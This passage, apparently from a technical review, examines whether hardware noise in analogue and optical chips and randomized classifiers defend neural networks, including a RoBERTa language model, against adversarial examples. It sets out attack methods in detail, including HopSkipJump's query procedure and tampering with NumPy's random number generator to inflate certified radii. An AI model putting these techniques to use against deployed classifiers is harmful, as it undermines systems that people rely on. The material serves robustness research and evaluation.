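The researchers attacked all four versions with PGD, repeating each test ten times. Output noise gave more protection than weight noise. Using fresh noise instead of fixed noise gave no additional protection. In a separate test, they mixed weight and output noise while holding the loss of accuracy at 5%, and the attack became less successful as the share of output noise grew. The real chip, which has both kinds of noise, lay between the two extremes.

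They suggest that output noise protects more than weight noise because it adds an error of the same typical size whatever the input. With weight noise n, a column returns (w + n)·x, and the error n·x has a standard deviation proportional to the length of x, so weight noise has little effect when most of a layer's inputs are zero or small.

Lammie and colleagues conclude that whether the noise depends on the input matters much more than its location. Their experiment cannot separate the two, because all the weight noise depended on the input and none of the output noise did. Testing output noise scaled to the length of the input vector x would separate them.

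The result also weakens the case that noisy gradients provide the protection. In a single layer, the derivative of (w + n)·x with respect to x is w + n, so weight noise n disturbs the gradient directly. Adding noise to the output w·x leaves the derivative at w. Output noise can still affect the gradient of a deep network by switching later neurons on or off, but if noisy gradients were the main cause, one might expect weight noise to protect at least as well as output noise.

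### What this means for unpredictability

In simulations by Lammie and colleagues, fixed noise protected against adversarial examples as well as unpredictable noise did. They nevertheless illustrate the case for unpredictability with an adversarial stop sign that a deterministic chip misclassifies and a noisy one classifies correctly.

The researchers generally prepared and tested each attack on the same platform, but the preprint does not specify whether they drew new fixed noise in between. If the noise stayed the same, the attacker was working on an ordinary deterministic network and could compute its exact gradient. The protection then cannot have come from unpredictability, so the noise must have made the network itself harder to fool. If the researchers drew new noise, the attacker faced what amounted to an unfamiliar chip, and unpredictability between chips could explain the result.

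In either case, drawing new noise on every run brought no measurable benefit. This result comes from one attack on one small network, at a 5% loss of accuracy. An attack that averaged over the noise might have shown a difference between fresh and fixed noise, but it could only have made fresh noise look worse, because averaging doesn't help the attacker against fixed noise.

The effect of drift supports the same conclusion. In simulation, the network's accuracy fell from 87.1% just after programming to 83.7% after a day and 80.9% after a week, while attacks tended to become slightly less successful. Drift is slow enough to be practically constant during an attack on one image, so its effect does not depend on unpredictable changes between runs.

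### Attacking with the chip in the loop

A stronger attacker has the chip and can measure what happens inside it. Lammie and colleagues tested this case with the attack described earlier, in which PGD runs the forward pass on the chip and the backward pass through a software copy with fitted weights. To fit the weights, they sent 2,000 random input vectors through each crossbar and recorded the outputs. During each forward pass, they also recorded the inputs to every layer and the final logits, and used them to compute the gradient through the copy.

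The fit is a form of least squares, and 2,000 measurements are enough for the attacker to learn the programming errors accurately. Each column has at most 256 unknown weights. If the inputs have a standard deviation of 1 and each output has an independent random error of size s, ordinary least squares recovers each weight to within about s/√(2,000 − 256), or s/42.

The attack is slow because each step depends on the previous result, so the chip cannot process the steps in parallel. The conductances drift in the meantime, so the attacker may have to repeat the fit. The researchers used 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, 100 from each class. They also attacked the chip with OnePixel, which needs only the output logits, not the fitted weights.

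Both attacks succeeded more often when prepared on the physical chip than on its software model, so measuring the actual chip helps the attacker. They were still less successful than attacks prepared and tested on the simulated digital chip. Lammie and colleagues take this as evidence that the analogue chip is robust even when the attacker has full access.

The attack did not use EOT, which was an obvious weakness. It averaged over the noise when fitting the weights, but Lammie and colleagues describe no averaging over repeated runs of the same image, and each gradient relied on one noisy forward pass. OnePixel had a similar problem, since one candidate change could look better than another purely by chance, because of the noise. Comparing averages over several runs would reduce such mistakes.

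The attacker had a noise-free forward pass at every step on the deterministic digital chip, but had to work with whatever noise each pass contained on the analogue chip. The remaining gap between the two chips is therefore an upper limit on the protection against this attacker.

The main experiment also casts doubt on Lammie and colleagues' argument that adversarial examples made for one analogue chip are of little use against many others. The attacker prepared the images on a general model of the chip, without measuring that device's errors, and the images fooled the physical chip about as often as they fooled the model. Images tuned to one chip may work less well on another, but an attacker targeting many chips could use the general model instead. The experiment does not settle how easily an attacker could obtain or measure such a chip.

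### Larger networks and a language task

The chip cannot hold large networks, so Lammie and colleagues simulated two of them using a software model of the chip. One network classified photographs of 10,000 plant and animal species. Its accuracy was 60.1% in ordinary software and 57.7% on the chip model. The chip model was again the hardest platform to fool with each of the three attacks.

The other was RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, roughly 30 times as many as the chip can store. Its task, MNLI, was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy was 86.2% in ordinary software, 85.7% after hardware-aware training, 82.7% on the simulated digital chip and 82.0% on the analogue chip model.

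A small change to a sentence is harder to define than a small change to a pixel. The text attack, GBDA, searches for a probability distribution over replacement words and penalises replacements that change the meaning. The analogue model was again the hardest to fool across a range of settings.

It is unclear how many of the successful attacks were real adversarial examples. In one published sample, Poirot replied "no" in the first sentence, and the second stated that he agreed. The correct answer was "contradiction". The attack replaced "no" with "mage", which removes the contradiction, so a model would have been right to change its answer. The automatic similarity score for this pair was 0.96 out of 1. A comparison between platforms may still be fair, since all faced the same kind of attack, but it partly measures how readily each model responds to a real change of meaning.

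Lammie and colleagues expect the protection to shrink as devices and circuits improve, and suggest that designers could add noise on purpose. Most work in the field aims to reduce noise. *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems* (Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for removing errors, including error-correcting codes and splitting each number across several devices.

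### A secret optical matrix

Light can also do the multiplication. Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, built a defence around an optical processing unit, which sends light through a material that scatters it in a complicated but stable way. For an input x of zeros and ones, the device measures

y = |Ux|²,

where U is a large matrix of random complex numbers set by the scattering material. The matrix is the same on every run, so the defence relies on fixed variation that the attacker doesn't know. Even someone who takes over the computer cannot read U from its memory, because U is not stored there.

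Cappelli and colleagues replaced one of the last layers of a VGG-16 network with this device. They did not know U either, so they could not train the network in the ordinary way. Instead, they trained the earlier layers by sending the output error back through a different random matrix, a method called direct feedback alignment.

Under PGD, the defended network was 20 to 40 percentage points more accurate than the undefended one. Cappelli and colleagues call this a white-box test, but the attacker did not know U, which is part of the network's weights, and had to use a different random matrix on the backward pass.

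Black-box tests, run on a simulated device, avoid this objection. The strongest attack, which searches over combinations of pixel blocks using up to 15,000 queries, fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 network on every image and the defended one on 70%. Secrecy of the weights cannot explain this gain, because the attack never uses them. When the researchers removed parts of the defence one at a time, they found that most of the benefit came from rounding the layer's inputs to zeros and ones, especially when combined with the random projection. Rounding makes the output change in jumps, which makes it harder to search by small improvements.

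An attacker with access to the device can estimate U by sending in chosen patterns and measuring the light. For a matrix with 10,000 inputs and 100,000 outputs, Cappelli and colleagues put the time at 72 minutes for a relative error of 32% and 19 hours for 8%. The matrix in their PGD tests had only 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs. If the time follows their scaling formula, MN log N for N inputs and M outputs, the same methods would take roughly 12 seconds and 3 minutes.

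The defender can respond by changing the wavelength of the light, which produces a new matrix, and retraining the last part of the network. The secret matrix is therefore replaceable, as Carlini and colleagues require, but whether an attacker can extract it by querying depends on how often the defender changes it.

In a follow-up paper, *ROPUST*, Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021) added the optical layer to nine networks that were already robust, and accuracy under attack rose for all of them. To test partial knowledge of U, they gave a simulated attacker a mixture of the true matrix and a random one, with only some of the columns correct. Accuracy under attack fell sharply once the attacker knew enough columns with enough precision.

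The best published recovery method did not reach that point. It finds a matrix that reproduces the measured light well but may differ from the true U. The researchers used this matrix only to compute gradients through the real device. An attacker could instead use it to build a complete surrogate, where matching the outputs matters more than finding the true matrix.

More recently, in *The Unlikely Hero*, Lu, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed using the errors of photonic neural networks as a built-in defence, much as Roy and colleagues had done for memristors. Klein used the fluctuations of chaotic light as a controllable source of randomness, but to estimate a network's uncertainty rather than to resist attacks.

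## Whether protection comes from randomness or from averaging

In the simulations of the IBM chip, fixed noise protected a network as well as fresh noise did, which suggests that the protection did not come from unpredictability. Still, game theory describes a situation in which an unpredictable choice clearly helps, which is the strongest argument for randomised classifiers.

### The case for an unpredictable choice

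Suppose an image is a single number x, currently 0, and the attacker may move it by at most 1. Classifier A mislabels the image if x is above 0.5, and classifier B mislabels it if x is below −0.5. The attacker can fool A by moving x up and B by moving it down, so each classifier has 0% robust accuracy on this image. If the defender instead tosses a coin to choose between A and B after the attacker has chosen x, the attacker's change can fool only one of them, so the label is right at least half the time.

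*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) names this arrangement after matching pennies, a game in which two players secretly choose heads or tails and one wins if the coins match. If no single change fools more than one of k classifiers, a uniformly random choice among them is right with probability 1 − 1/k. The paper's extreme example has infinitely many linear classifiers, one for each direction in which the attacker could move. Each classifier is fooled by exactly one change within the attacker's budget, and that change fools no other. Every classifier has 0% robust accuracy alone, but a uniformly random choice among them has 100%.

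Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved a general version for two-class problems in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They start with any deterministic classifier h₁, find the best attack on it, and find the classifier h₂ that does best on the attacked data. Using h₁ with a suitable probability and h₂ otherwise gives a lower worst-case risk than using h₁ alone. The mixture also exposes the defender to attacks on h₂, but each attack works only some of the time. In a small illustrated example, the attacker succeeds on 8 points against the original classifier, 7 after adversarial training, and an average of 6.5 against the mixture.

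The proof assumes that the attacker does not randomise and that they are penalised slightly, either for each image they change or for the size of the changes. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) lets both sides randomise and proves that approximate equilibria exist, in which neither side can gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategy.

### With two classes, a fixed rule does as well

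Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also proved a result that points the other way. For any randomised classifier with two classes, some deterministic classifier is at least as robust against an attacker who pays no penalty. Let h(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier answers "cat", and let h^α be the fixed rule that answers "cat" whenever h(x) is above a threshold α. If R is the share of errors under the best attack, then

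R(h) ≥ ∫₀¹ R(h^α) dα ≥ the lowest R(h^α).

The randomised classifier does no better than the average over all thresholds, and the best threshold is at least as good as the average.

Suppose a defender has images of 50 cats and 50 dogs, and tosses a coin to choose which of two classifiers labels each one. For 30 of the cats and 10 of the dogs, an attacker can fool either classifier but never both with the same change. Both classifiers always get the other 60 images right. The coin toss gets those 60 right and, on average, half of the remaining 40, for 80% robust accuracy. The defender could instead run both classifiers and answer "cat" if either one does. The attacker can then fool the defender only on the 10 vulnerable dogs, so robust accuracy is 90%. Requiring both classifiers to answer "cat" gives 70%, so the coin toss's robust accuracy is the average of the two rules' accuracies.

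This doesn't contradict the theorem by Pinot and colleagues, which compares the mixture with their original classifier and penalises the attacker. But it does mean that, with two classes, the benefit in the matching-pennies argument comes from having two different classifiers, which a deterministic rule can also use. Choosing between them at random saves computation, because only one classifier runs per image.

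When noise is added to the input, the deterministic rule is a vote over noisy copies of the input. It estimates how often the noisy classifier answers "cat" and compares that frequency with a threshold.

With three or more classes, a randomised classifier can be more robust than any deterministic one. For example, if images of a cat, a dog and a fox lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and an attacker can move each image by up to 0.55, the attacker can move any two images to the same point, but not all three. A deterministic classifier must give that point a single label, so the attacker succeeds on at least one image in every pair. At most one of the three images is therefore safe, and robust accuracy is at most 33%. A classifier that chooses between the two possible labels with equal probability in each shared region is right half the time on each image under attack,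 which gives a robust accuracy of 50%.

*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs several such cases in which randomising significantly lowers the best achievable risk, and identifies three conditions that the data must meet for randomness to help. Because these cases were built for that purpose, they do not show how large the benefit is for photographs.

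### Changes that fool several networks at once

Matching pennies requires that a change which fools one network fails on the other. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly how much a coin toss gains from this. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of images on which an attacker can make each network wrong, and let q be the share on which the attacker can fool either network but not both with the same change. The coin toss has risk

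η = ½ (η₁ + η₂ − q).

Choosing between the two networks with equal probability beats always using the better one only if q is greater than |η₁ − η₂|. If q is smaller, the defender should always use the better network. No other odds can do better than both of these options, so there is never a reason to use one network, say, 90% of the time.

Pinot and colleagues used uneven odds in their CIFAR-10 tests. They trained one network adversarially and a second one in the ordinary way on adversarial examples made for the first. Choosing the second network 20% of the time gave 55% accuracy under an averaging PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag later reproduced this defence and broke it with their ARC attack.

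Simple arithmetic would have exposed the problem without a new attack. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's copy, the defender used the adversarially trained network about 90% of the time, and PGD fooled that network on 54% of images. Attacking it alone would therefore cause errors on at least 49% of runs, leaving at most 51% accuracy. The averaging attack, which targeted both networks, left accuracy higher, at 61.1%. Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the odds of using each network and attacked with ARC, and found the defence strongest when it never used the second network.

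They also tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each was about 87% accurate on adversarial examples made for the others but was completely fooled by examples made for itself. With a budget of 8/255, a random choice among the three was 43.4% accurate under the averaging attack and 14.9% under ARC. It would have been right about two thirds of the time if, as in matching pennies, no change could fool two networks at once. On a typical image, then, one change fooled two or all three networks, even though examples made for one rarely worked on another.

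In the 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag designed a better training method, BARRE, which trains each new network on adversarial examples for the whole random ensemble. They tested it with ARC on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 networks:

| Defence | Robust accuracy | Networks run per image |
|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 48.7% | 1 |
| Random choice among four, trained separately | 51.4% | 1 |
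| Random choice among four, trained with BARRE | 52.1% | 1 |
| Average of four, trained to work together | 52.2% | 4 |

Choosing one of the four networks at random raised robust accuracy by about three percentage points. If all four had been as robust as the single network, and no change to an input had fooled two at once, the risk would have been a quarter of the single network's 51.3%, giving 87% robust accuracy. Most of this theoretical benefit is lost because the networks share weaknesses. The averaged ensemble was as robust as the random one but needed four times the computation, so randomness has a real advantage on a small device.

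A noisy chip also chooses at random, from a very large set of slightly different versions of one network. Those versions probably share more weaknesses than separately trained networks do. Some kinds of noise cannot create a game like matching pennies. If a chip running a two-class classifier adds noise only to the final score, the best attack is the input change that lowers the score the most, whatever the noise is. Random noise is then no better than adding the best fixed offset to the score.

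### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues put into its standard form in 2019, is the best-supported defence that uses noise. It starts with an ordinary classifier f and defines a new one:

g(x) = the class c for which P( f(x + r) = c ) is largest.

Here r is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for every pixel value. The noise is random, but the probabilities are fixed, so g is deterministic. Its guarantee applies to the result of a vote over infinitely many noisy copies, not to any single noisy run.

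The radius formula that Samavatian and colleagues borrowed for their detector was designed for g. With pA and pB as the probabilities of the most common label and the runner-up, no change with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the result. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof works because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the probability of the most common label cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). For d = 0.3, it falls from 90% to 75% at worst, while the runner-up's probability rises from 10% to at most 25%. At d = 0.64 both could reach 50%, so the guarantee no longer holds. Within that distance, the guarantee holds against stronger attacks too, because the proof assumes nothing about gradients or the attacker's computing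 power.

The protected distance of 0.64 is short. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about 3 of the 255 brightness steps. The common limit of 8 steps per value allows changes of length up to 1.74.

A real system also has to estimate pA from a limited number of runs. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The system takes a small sample to find the most common label, then a much larger one to calculate a lower bound on pA, and uses 1 minus that bound for pB. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the bound at 99.9% confidence is only 93.3%, which gives a radius of 1.5σ. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 runs.

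### Whether chip noise can inherit the guarantee

Noise from a chip would have to meet three conditions. It must enter at the input, because the proof treats a change to the image as a shift in the centre of the noise. Its distribution must be known and must not depend on the image. The draws must be independent, because the bound on pA counts each run as a separate observation. If a chip repeats the same error 100 times, the 100 matching labels amount to one observation.

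| Condition | Voltage faults | Analogue noise |
|---|---|---|
| Enters at the input | No, faults occur in multiplications throughout the network | No, but output noise in the first layer comes close |
| Known distribution, the same for every image | No, faults depend on the numbers multiplied and on voltage and temperature | Not for weight noise, which grows with the input; possible for output noise |
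| Independent draws | Doubtful, since some faults recur in the same bits | Only in part, because of programming errors, drift and 1/f noise |

Voltage faults clearly fail the first two conditions. The error rate is also so sensitive to voltage that even a distribution measured in the factory might soon be wrong.

Analogue output noise has a better chance of providing a guarantee. If the first layer computes Wx and adds Gaussian noise of known strength that does not depend on x, the proof applies to Wx instead of the pixels. Noise in later layers does not invalidate the proof if it is independent of the first layer's noise. If W can stretch a change to the image by at most a factor s, the guaranteed distance in pixels is the distance for Wx divided by s. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, s = 2 and the same probabilities as before, the guaranteed distance in pixels is only 0.064. A designer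 would have to cancel or measure the fixed errors and deliberately increase the noise, which also reduces accuracy.

A simpler option is to add Gaussian noise to the pixels and then run the network on a reliable chip. The hardware noise could supply the random numbers, but the guarantee would come from the vote.

### Freezing the noise

If randomness itself protects a network, using the same noise every time should weaken the defence. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tested this on three defences. They made each defence deterministic by resetting the random seed before each prediction, and attacked both the random and deterministic versions with PGD on CIFAR-10.

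For randomised smoothing, the fixed and random versions were equally robust once the vote used about five noisy copies, compared with 100 in the original design. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from combining several predictions around the image.

The second defence uses an energy-based model, a network that both classifies an image and scores how realistic it looks. The defence adds noise to the image, then adjusts the pixels step by step to make it more realistic. The fixed and random versions behaved almost identically, whether the defence combined one, two or five runs of this process.

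Diffusion purification gave a different result. It adds noise to the image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (an image generator trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones) and classifies what remains. Lucas and colleagues tried cycling through a set number of noise patterns:

| Noise | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same pattern every time | 67% |
| Two patterns in alternation | 83% |
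| New noise every time | 88% |

Rotating through three patterns worked as well as generating new noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the deterministic cleaning step provides most of the robustness, since 67% is about three quarters of 88%.

The other 21 points could come from real unpredictability or from a weak attack. When the pattern was fixed, PGD could fit its changes to it, and the defence misclassified 33% of images, including those it already got wrong without an attack. If all of those changes failed on a second pattern, alternating between the two would halve the errors to about 17%, leaving the 83% accuracy that was observed. This looks like matching pennies, but so did the three networks with different weaknesses until ARC searched for changes that worked on several of them.

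An attacker who knows both patterns could average their gradients exactly, with twice the computation. Lucas and colleagues do not describe such an attack. Two known patterns provide very little unpredictability, so the second one probably does not add 16 points of real robustness. The 67% is the more reliable figure for the cleaning step, because the attacker's gradient is then taken through the same computation that produces the label.

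If the seed is fixed and the attacker knows it, smoothing loses its theoretical guarantee, because the attacker can tailor the change to the particular noise samples in the vote. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that a vote over fixed draws can retain nearly all the robustness of the random version if the number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of changes available to the attacker. For CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 brightness steps, each of the 3,072 values can shift in 17 ways. The natural logarithm of 17^3,072 is about 8,700, so the theorem requires thousands of draws. Lucas and colleagues needed only about five against PGD, but a stronger attack might exploit such a small set.

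Freezing the noise also makes a defence easier to test, because with fresh noise an evaluator could not tell whether a wrong label came from an adversarial example or from that particular draw of the noise. Lucas and colleagues take a slice of the input space with between one and six dimensions, check points on a regular grid across it (for example, 1,001 points along a line), and run PGD in the same slice. If the grid finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, the defence is probably hiding gradients. On an undefended network, a single PGD run found 92% of the images that any method showed to be vulnerable. On k-winners-take-all, the deterministic defence with abrupt gradients, it found 63%, while the grid found 95%.

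### Repeated attempts

Fresh noise also lets an attacker retry the same image. If each run is independently right with probability p, all N runs are right with probability p^N. A classifier that is right 99% of the time on an image has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of being right on all 100 attempts.

Lucas and colleagues measured this effect by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouping the results into votes. The randomised version of smoothing became less accurate than the fixed one as the number of attempts grew, even when each vote used 100 copies.

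Frozen noise is better on average, though not on every image. Suppose a classifier with fresh noise is right 99% of the time on each of 1,000 images. Freezing the noise makes it always right on about 990 of them and always wrong on about 10. With fresh noise, it gets only about 366 images right on all of 100 attempts. But an attacker who can choose any of the 1,000 images needs only one of the 10 that the frozen classifier always gets wrong, and can reuse it every time.

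Gnecco Heredia and colleagues instead use expected accuracy, which measures how often the classifier is right over the long run. This is the right measure when each attempt is a separate event with its own consequences. Counting repeated attempts is more realistic when the attacker can query the classifier easily, failures have no consequences and one success is enough, as when someone keeps uploading a banned picture to a website until the filter lets it through. A door that locks people out after three failed face scans allows far fewer attempts. A camera in a car takes many pictures of the same sign, but the car's software can combine them before acting.

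Having several attackers or several targets has the same effect as allowing several attempts. Disguised malware evaded the undervolted detector 4.2% of the time. If each copy independently had a 4.2% chance of evading detection, a criminal who sent it to 20 computers running the detector would have a 58% chance of infecting at least one. If the detectors instead had identical fixed errors, they would all catch it or all miss it.

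Voting reduces the problem when the right label is clearly the most likely one. If a single run is wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote over five runs is wrong 0.9% of the time, but an attacker who tries 100 times still has a 58% chance of succeeding at least once. A vote over 21 runs is wrong about once in 740,000 votes, so 100 attempts almost never produce a success.

Caching stores the first answer for each image and returns it if the same image appears again. This prevents an attacker from getting new draws by repeating an image, without extra runs of the network, but changing one pixel by one brightness step still produces a new draw. A cache that also recognised near-copies would prevent this, but could return the wrong answer for a different image. The defender could instead calculate the seed from the image and a secret key. Repeated images would then get the same noise without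 being stored, but changing one pixel would still produce new noise.

### Attacks on the random number generator

The defences described so far assume that the noise has the distribution the defender expects. Dahiya and colleagues studied an attacker who can tamper with the random number generator behind randomised smoothing. The attacker wants the system to report too large a certified radius, so that a user trusts a prediction that a small change to the input could overturn.

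The formula's radius is proportional to σ, so if the real noise has half the standard deviation the system assumes, the formula gives twice the radius the measured probabilities justify. An attacker can also inflate the radius by changing the shape of the noise. If more of it falls close to zero, the noisy copies look more like the original image, so their labels agree more often and pA rises.

Dahiya and colleagues modified PCG64, the default random number generator in the widely used Python library NumPy. PCG64 produces 64-bit numbers, which NumPy turns into Gaussian noise. Eight bits choose a band of the bell curve, one sets the sign, and the other 55 set the position within the band. One attack turned negative values positive. Another halved the band number on some draws, which moved them closer to zero. The researchers then certified 500 CIFAR-10 images using the altered noise and compared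 the certified radii with those from the unmodified generator.

The largest radius was 81 times too big, but the attack that produced it made every value positive, which standard tests detect easily. The best-hidden version changed the band on only some of the draws. It inflated the radius by more than half on 7% of images, and by a factor of six at most. It passed a standard test for Gaussian noise on 5,000 values. Three tests from the US standards agency NIST detected it reliably only when run on more than 100,000 bits, although NIST's guidance allows running them on as few as 100.

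An inflated certified radius matters because adversarial examples become common just outside the true radius. Dahiya and colleagues cite ImageNet results from Cohen and colleagues, in which an attack succeeded 17% of the time at 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% of the time at twice the radius.

### What physical noise would fix

A physical noise source has no seed to steal, so an attacker who learns the software's internal state cannot calculate the next draw. It also removes the risk of a backdoor in the algorithm that generates the numbers. These advantages matter for defences that depend on an unpredictable choice, such as random precision switching.

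Smoothing depends more on the noise having the right distribution than on its physical origin, and physical noise does not guarantee that distribution. Dahiya and colleagues point out that a hardware generator's output can depend on conditions outside the designer's control, that its failures can be hard to notice, and that engineers cannot replay its draws to check a program. Software usually still converts the raw bits into Gaussian noise, and the attacks on the sign and band bits would work just as well there. An attacker who can heat the chip or disturb its power supply might also change the noise directly.

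Cryptographic systems commonly combine a physical source with an algorithm, so that both have to fail before an attacker can predict the output. This is less practical in machine learning. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 noisy copies takes about 307 million random numbers, and running the full set of NIST tests takes hours. A processor's true random number generator also slowed the malware detector far more than a software generator did.

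Dedicated noise hardware, such as Klein's chaotic light source, could save much of the time or energy spent generating noise for the vote in randomised smoothing. The device would need output measured to be Gaussian, independent draws, and regular checks that neither property has changed. The guaranteed radius would then be the same as with a good software generator.

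## Whether an informed attacker can work around hardware noise

Few hardware designers rely on a certified vote. Most argue that even an attacker who knows the design cannot prepare adversarial examples for a chip whose errors they cannot predict. The argument has four premises:

1. An attacker needs the gradient of the computation that the chip will actually perform.
2. Noise on the chip withholds that gradient.
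3. Averaging over many runs cannot recover it at a cost the attacker can bear.
4. Adversarial examples prepared on a surrogate fail on the real chip.

If any one of these is false, the attacker has a way in.

### Attacks that need no gradient

Some attacks use only the classifier's answers. The Square attack needs the scores, because it keeps a random patch only if the patch makes the right label less likely. HopSkipJump, which Islam and colleagues ran against their undervolted networks, needs only the label. It works as follows:

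1. Start from an image that the classifier already mislabels, such as random noise or a photograph of something else.
2. Move towards the original image, halving the remaining interval each time, until the attack reaches the boundary between the wrong label and the right one.
3. Send many slightly altered copies of the boundary image and note which label each one gets.
4. Average the alterations, adding those that gave a wrong label and subtracting those that gave the right one. The result approximates the gradient direction at the boundary.
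5. Take a step in that direction and return to step 2, which now ends closer to the original image.

Each query in step 3 gives one yes-or-no answer, so the attack needs thousands of them. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) compares success rates after 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 queries per image. One target was region-based classification, which classifies many random points around the image and combines the results. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump did about as well against it as BPDA, which uses the network's gradients. An attacker can therefore fool a randomised defence without using its gradients. However, combining many points probably makes this defence's labels vary less than those of a single noisy run.

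Noise does slow query attacks. These attacks depend on each answer belonging to exactly the image the attacker sent, which is no longer true once noise is added. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) describes a defence that adds a little noise to every input. It worked against eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with almost no loss of clean accuracy or speed. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) takes a similar approach. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) deals with randomness in the network's internal features, which is closer to what an analogue chip produces.

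Even weak noise can have a large effect on an attack. Suppose a helpful patch lowers the score of the right label by 0.01, and noise moves the score by a standard deviation of 0.05 from run to run. Comparing one run before the change with one run after it correctly identifies the patch as helpful only 56% of the time. An attack that stores the best score so far does even worse, because that score soon comes from a lucky run. The luckiest of 1,000 runs typically gives a score about 0.16 too low, which equals the combined effect of 16 helpful patches, so the attack starts rejecting real improvements.

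The attacker can average the scores from repeated runs of both images for every comparison. With about 200 runs of each image, the comparison is right 98% of the time. Less accuracy is enough at the start, when perhaps half of all patches help and the attack makes slow progress even if only 56% of its comparisons are right. Later, if only one patch in 20 helps and each of the others does as much harm as a helpful patch does good, the attack loses progress unless more than 95% of its comparisons are right. Reaching that accuracy takes about 135 runs of each image.

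Wrong labels harm HopSkipJump's halving search more than the averaging in step 4. A single wrong label makes the search discard the interval that contains the boundary, and labels are least reliable near the boundary. In the averaging step, if a share q of the labels is wrong, the useful part of the average is multiplied by 1 − 2q, so the attacker needs 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many queries. That is 4 times as many when a quarter of the labels are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are.

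*PopSkipJump* (2021) turns this into a practical attack. At every iteration it estimates the local noise level and repeats queries only as often as that level requires. Against randomised defences it performed as well as HopSkipJump does against the undefended networks, so the defences increased the number of queries needed but added no robustness to label-only attacks. At least part of small noise's earlier success therefore came from testing with attacks designed for deterministic classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues likewise gave little weight to a randomised defence's success against two older query attacks, because both do poorly against randomness in general.

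*ADS-C* (2026), a method for stopping competitors from copying a model through its answers, uses a disturbance that is a fixed function of the input, so a repeated query returns the same answer. It avoids fresh randomness on the grounds that anyone can undo it by repeating a query and combining the responses. That claim is slightly too strong for a noisy chip, because the average of many noisy outputs can differ from the noise-free output. But the attacker wants to fool the noisy chip, so the noisy average is more useful to them than the noise-free output.

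*Dashed Line Defense* (2026), *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) all propose defences against attacks that use the classifier's scores. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so random scaling does not hinder an attacker who uses only labels.

The first premise is therefore false. The need for extra queries can still protect an online service that charges for queries or limits them, but an attacker who owns the chip can run it as often as they like.

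### What the chip withholds

A chip built for inference doesn't compute gradients, whether or not it is noisy. The attacker computes them in software from the weights and the values inside the network, so the defence depends on how much of this information the noise hides.

Hardware noise hides less from an informed attacker than the defence's premise suggests. Noise added to a layer's output does not change that layer's derivative, and the attacker can measure fixed errors in the weights. Weight noise that is redrawn on each run does change the derivative, but in a single layer the average derivative equals the stored weights.

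An attacker may find it harder to get the measurements than to deal with the noise. Lammie and colleagues could use the chip's own software, but they suggest that an outsider could probe voltage traces or use a side channel, a physical signal that leaks information about the computation. The attacker would not need to choose the crossbar inputs, because values recorded during normal operation would also work. Without the direct traces, the attacker would have to combine other signals, and the attack would be weaker.

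Those are real obstacles, but noise doesn't cause them, since an outsider also couldn't read the internal values of a sealed chip that had no noise.

### How much noise a useful chip can have

How much averaging an attacker needs depends on the noise, and a chip can tolerate only a limited amount of noise if it must label ordinary images correctly. For example, the linear cat classifier has 10,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01 and gives the photograph a score of +2. Suppose every pixel is about 0.5 and each weight receives fresh, independent noise with standard deviation τ. The noise in the score then has a standard deviation of τ × 0.5 × √10,000, or 50τ.

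| Noise per weight | Noise in the score | Runs that label the clean photograph correctly | Gradient signs right after one draw | Draws for about 98% of signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | over 99.9% | 84% | 4 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 98% | 69% | 16 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 84% | 60% | 64 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 66% | 54% | 400 |

The last row is the earlier example where averaging can take hundreds of draws. A chip that noisy would mislabel the clean photograph on a third of its runs. If the noise is low enough for the chip to be useful, the attacker needs about 16 draws.

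A defender could keep the strong noise and average the score over 25 runs, which brings accuracy back to 98%. The attacker would still need 400 draws, but the defender would need 25 runs for every image, attacked or not.

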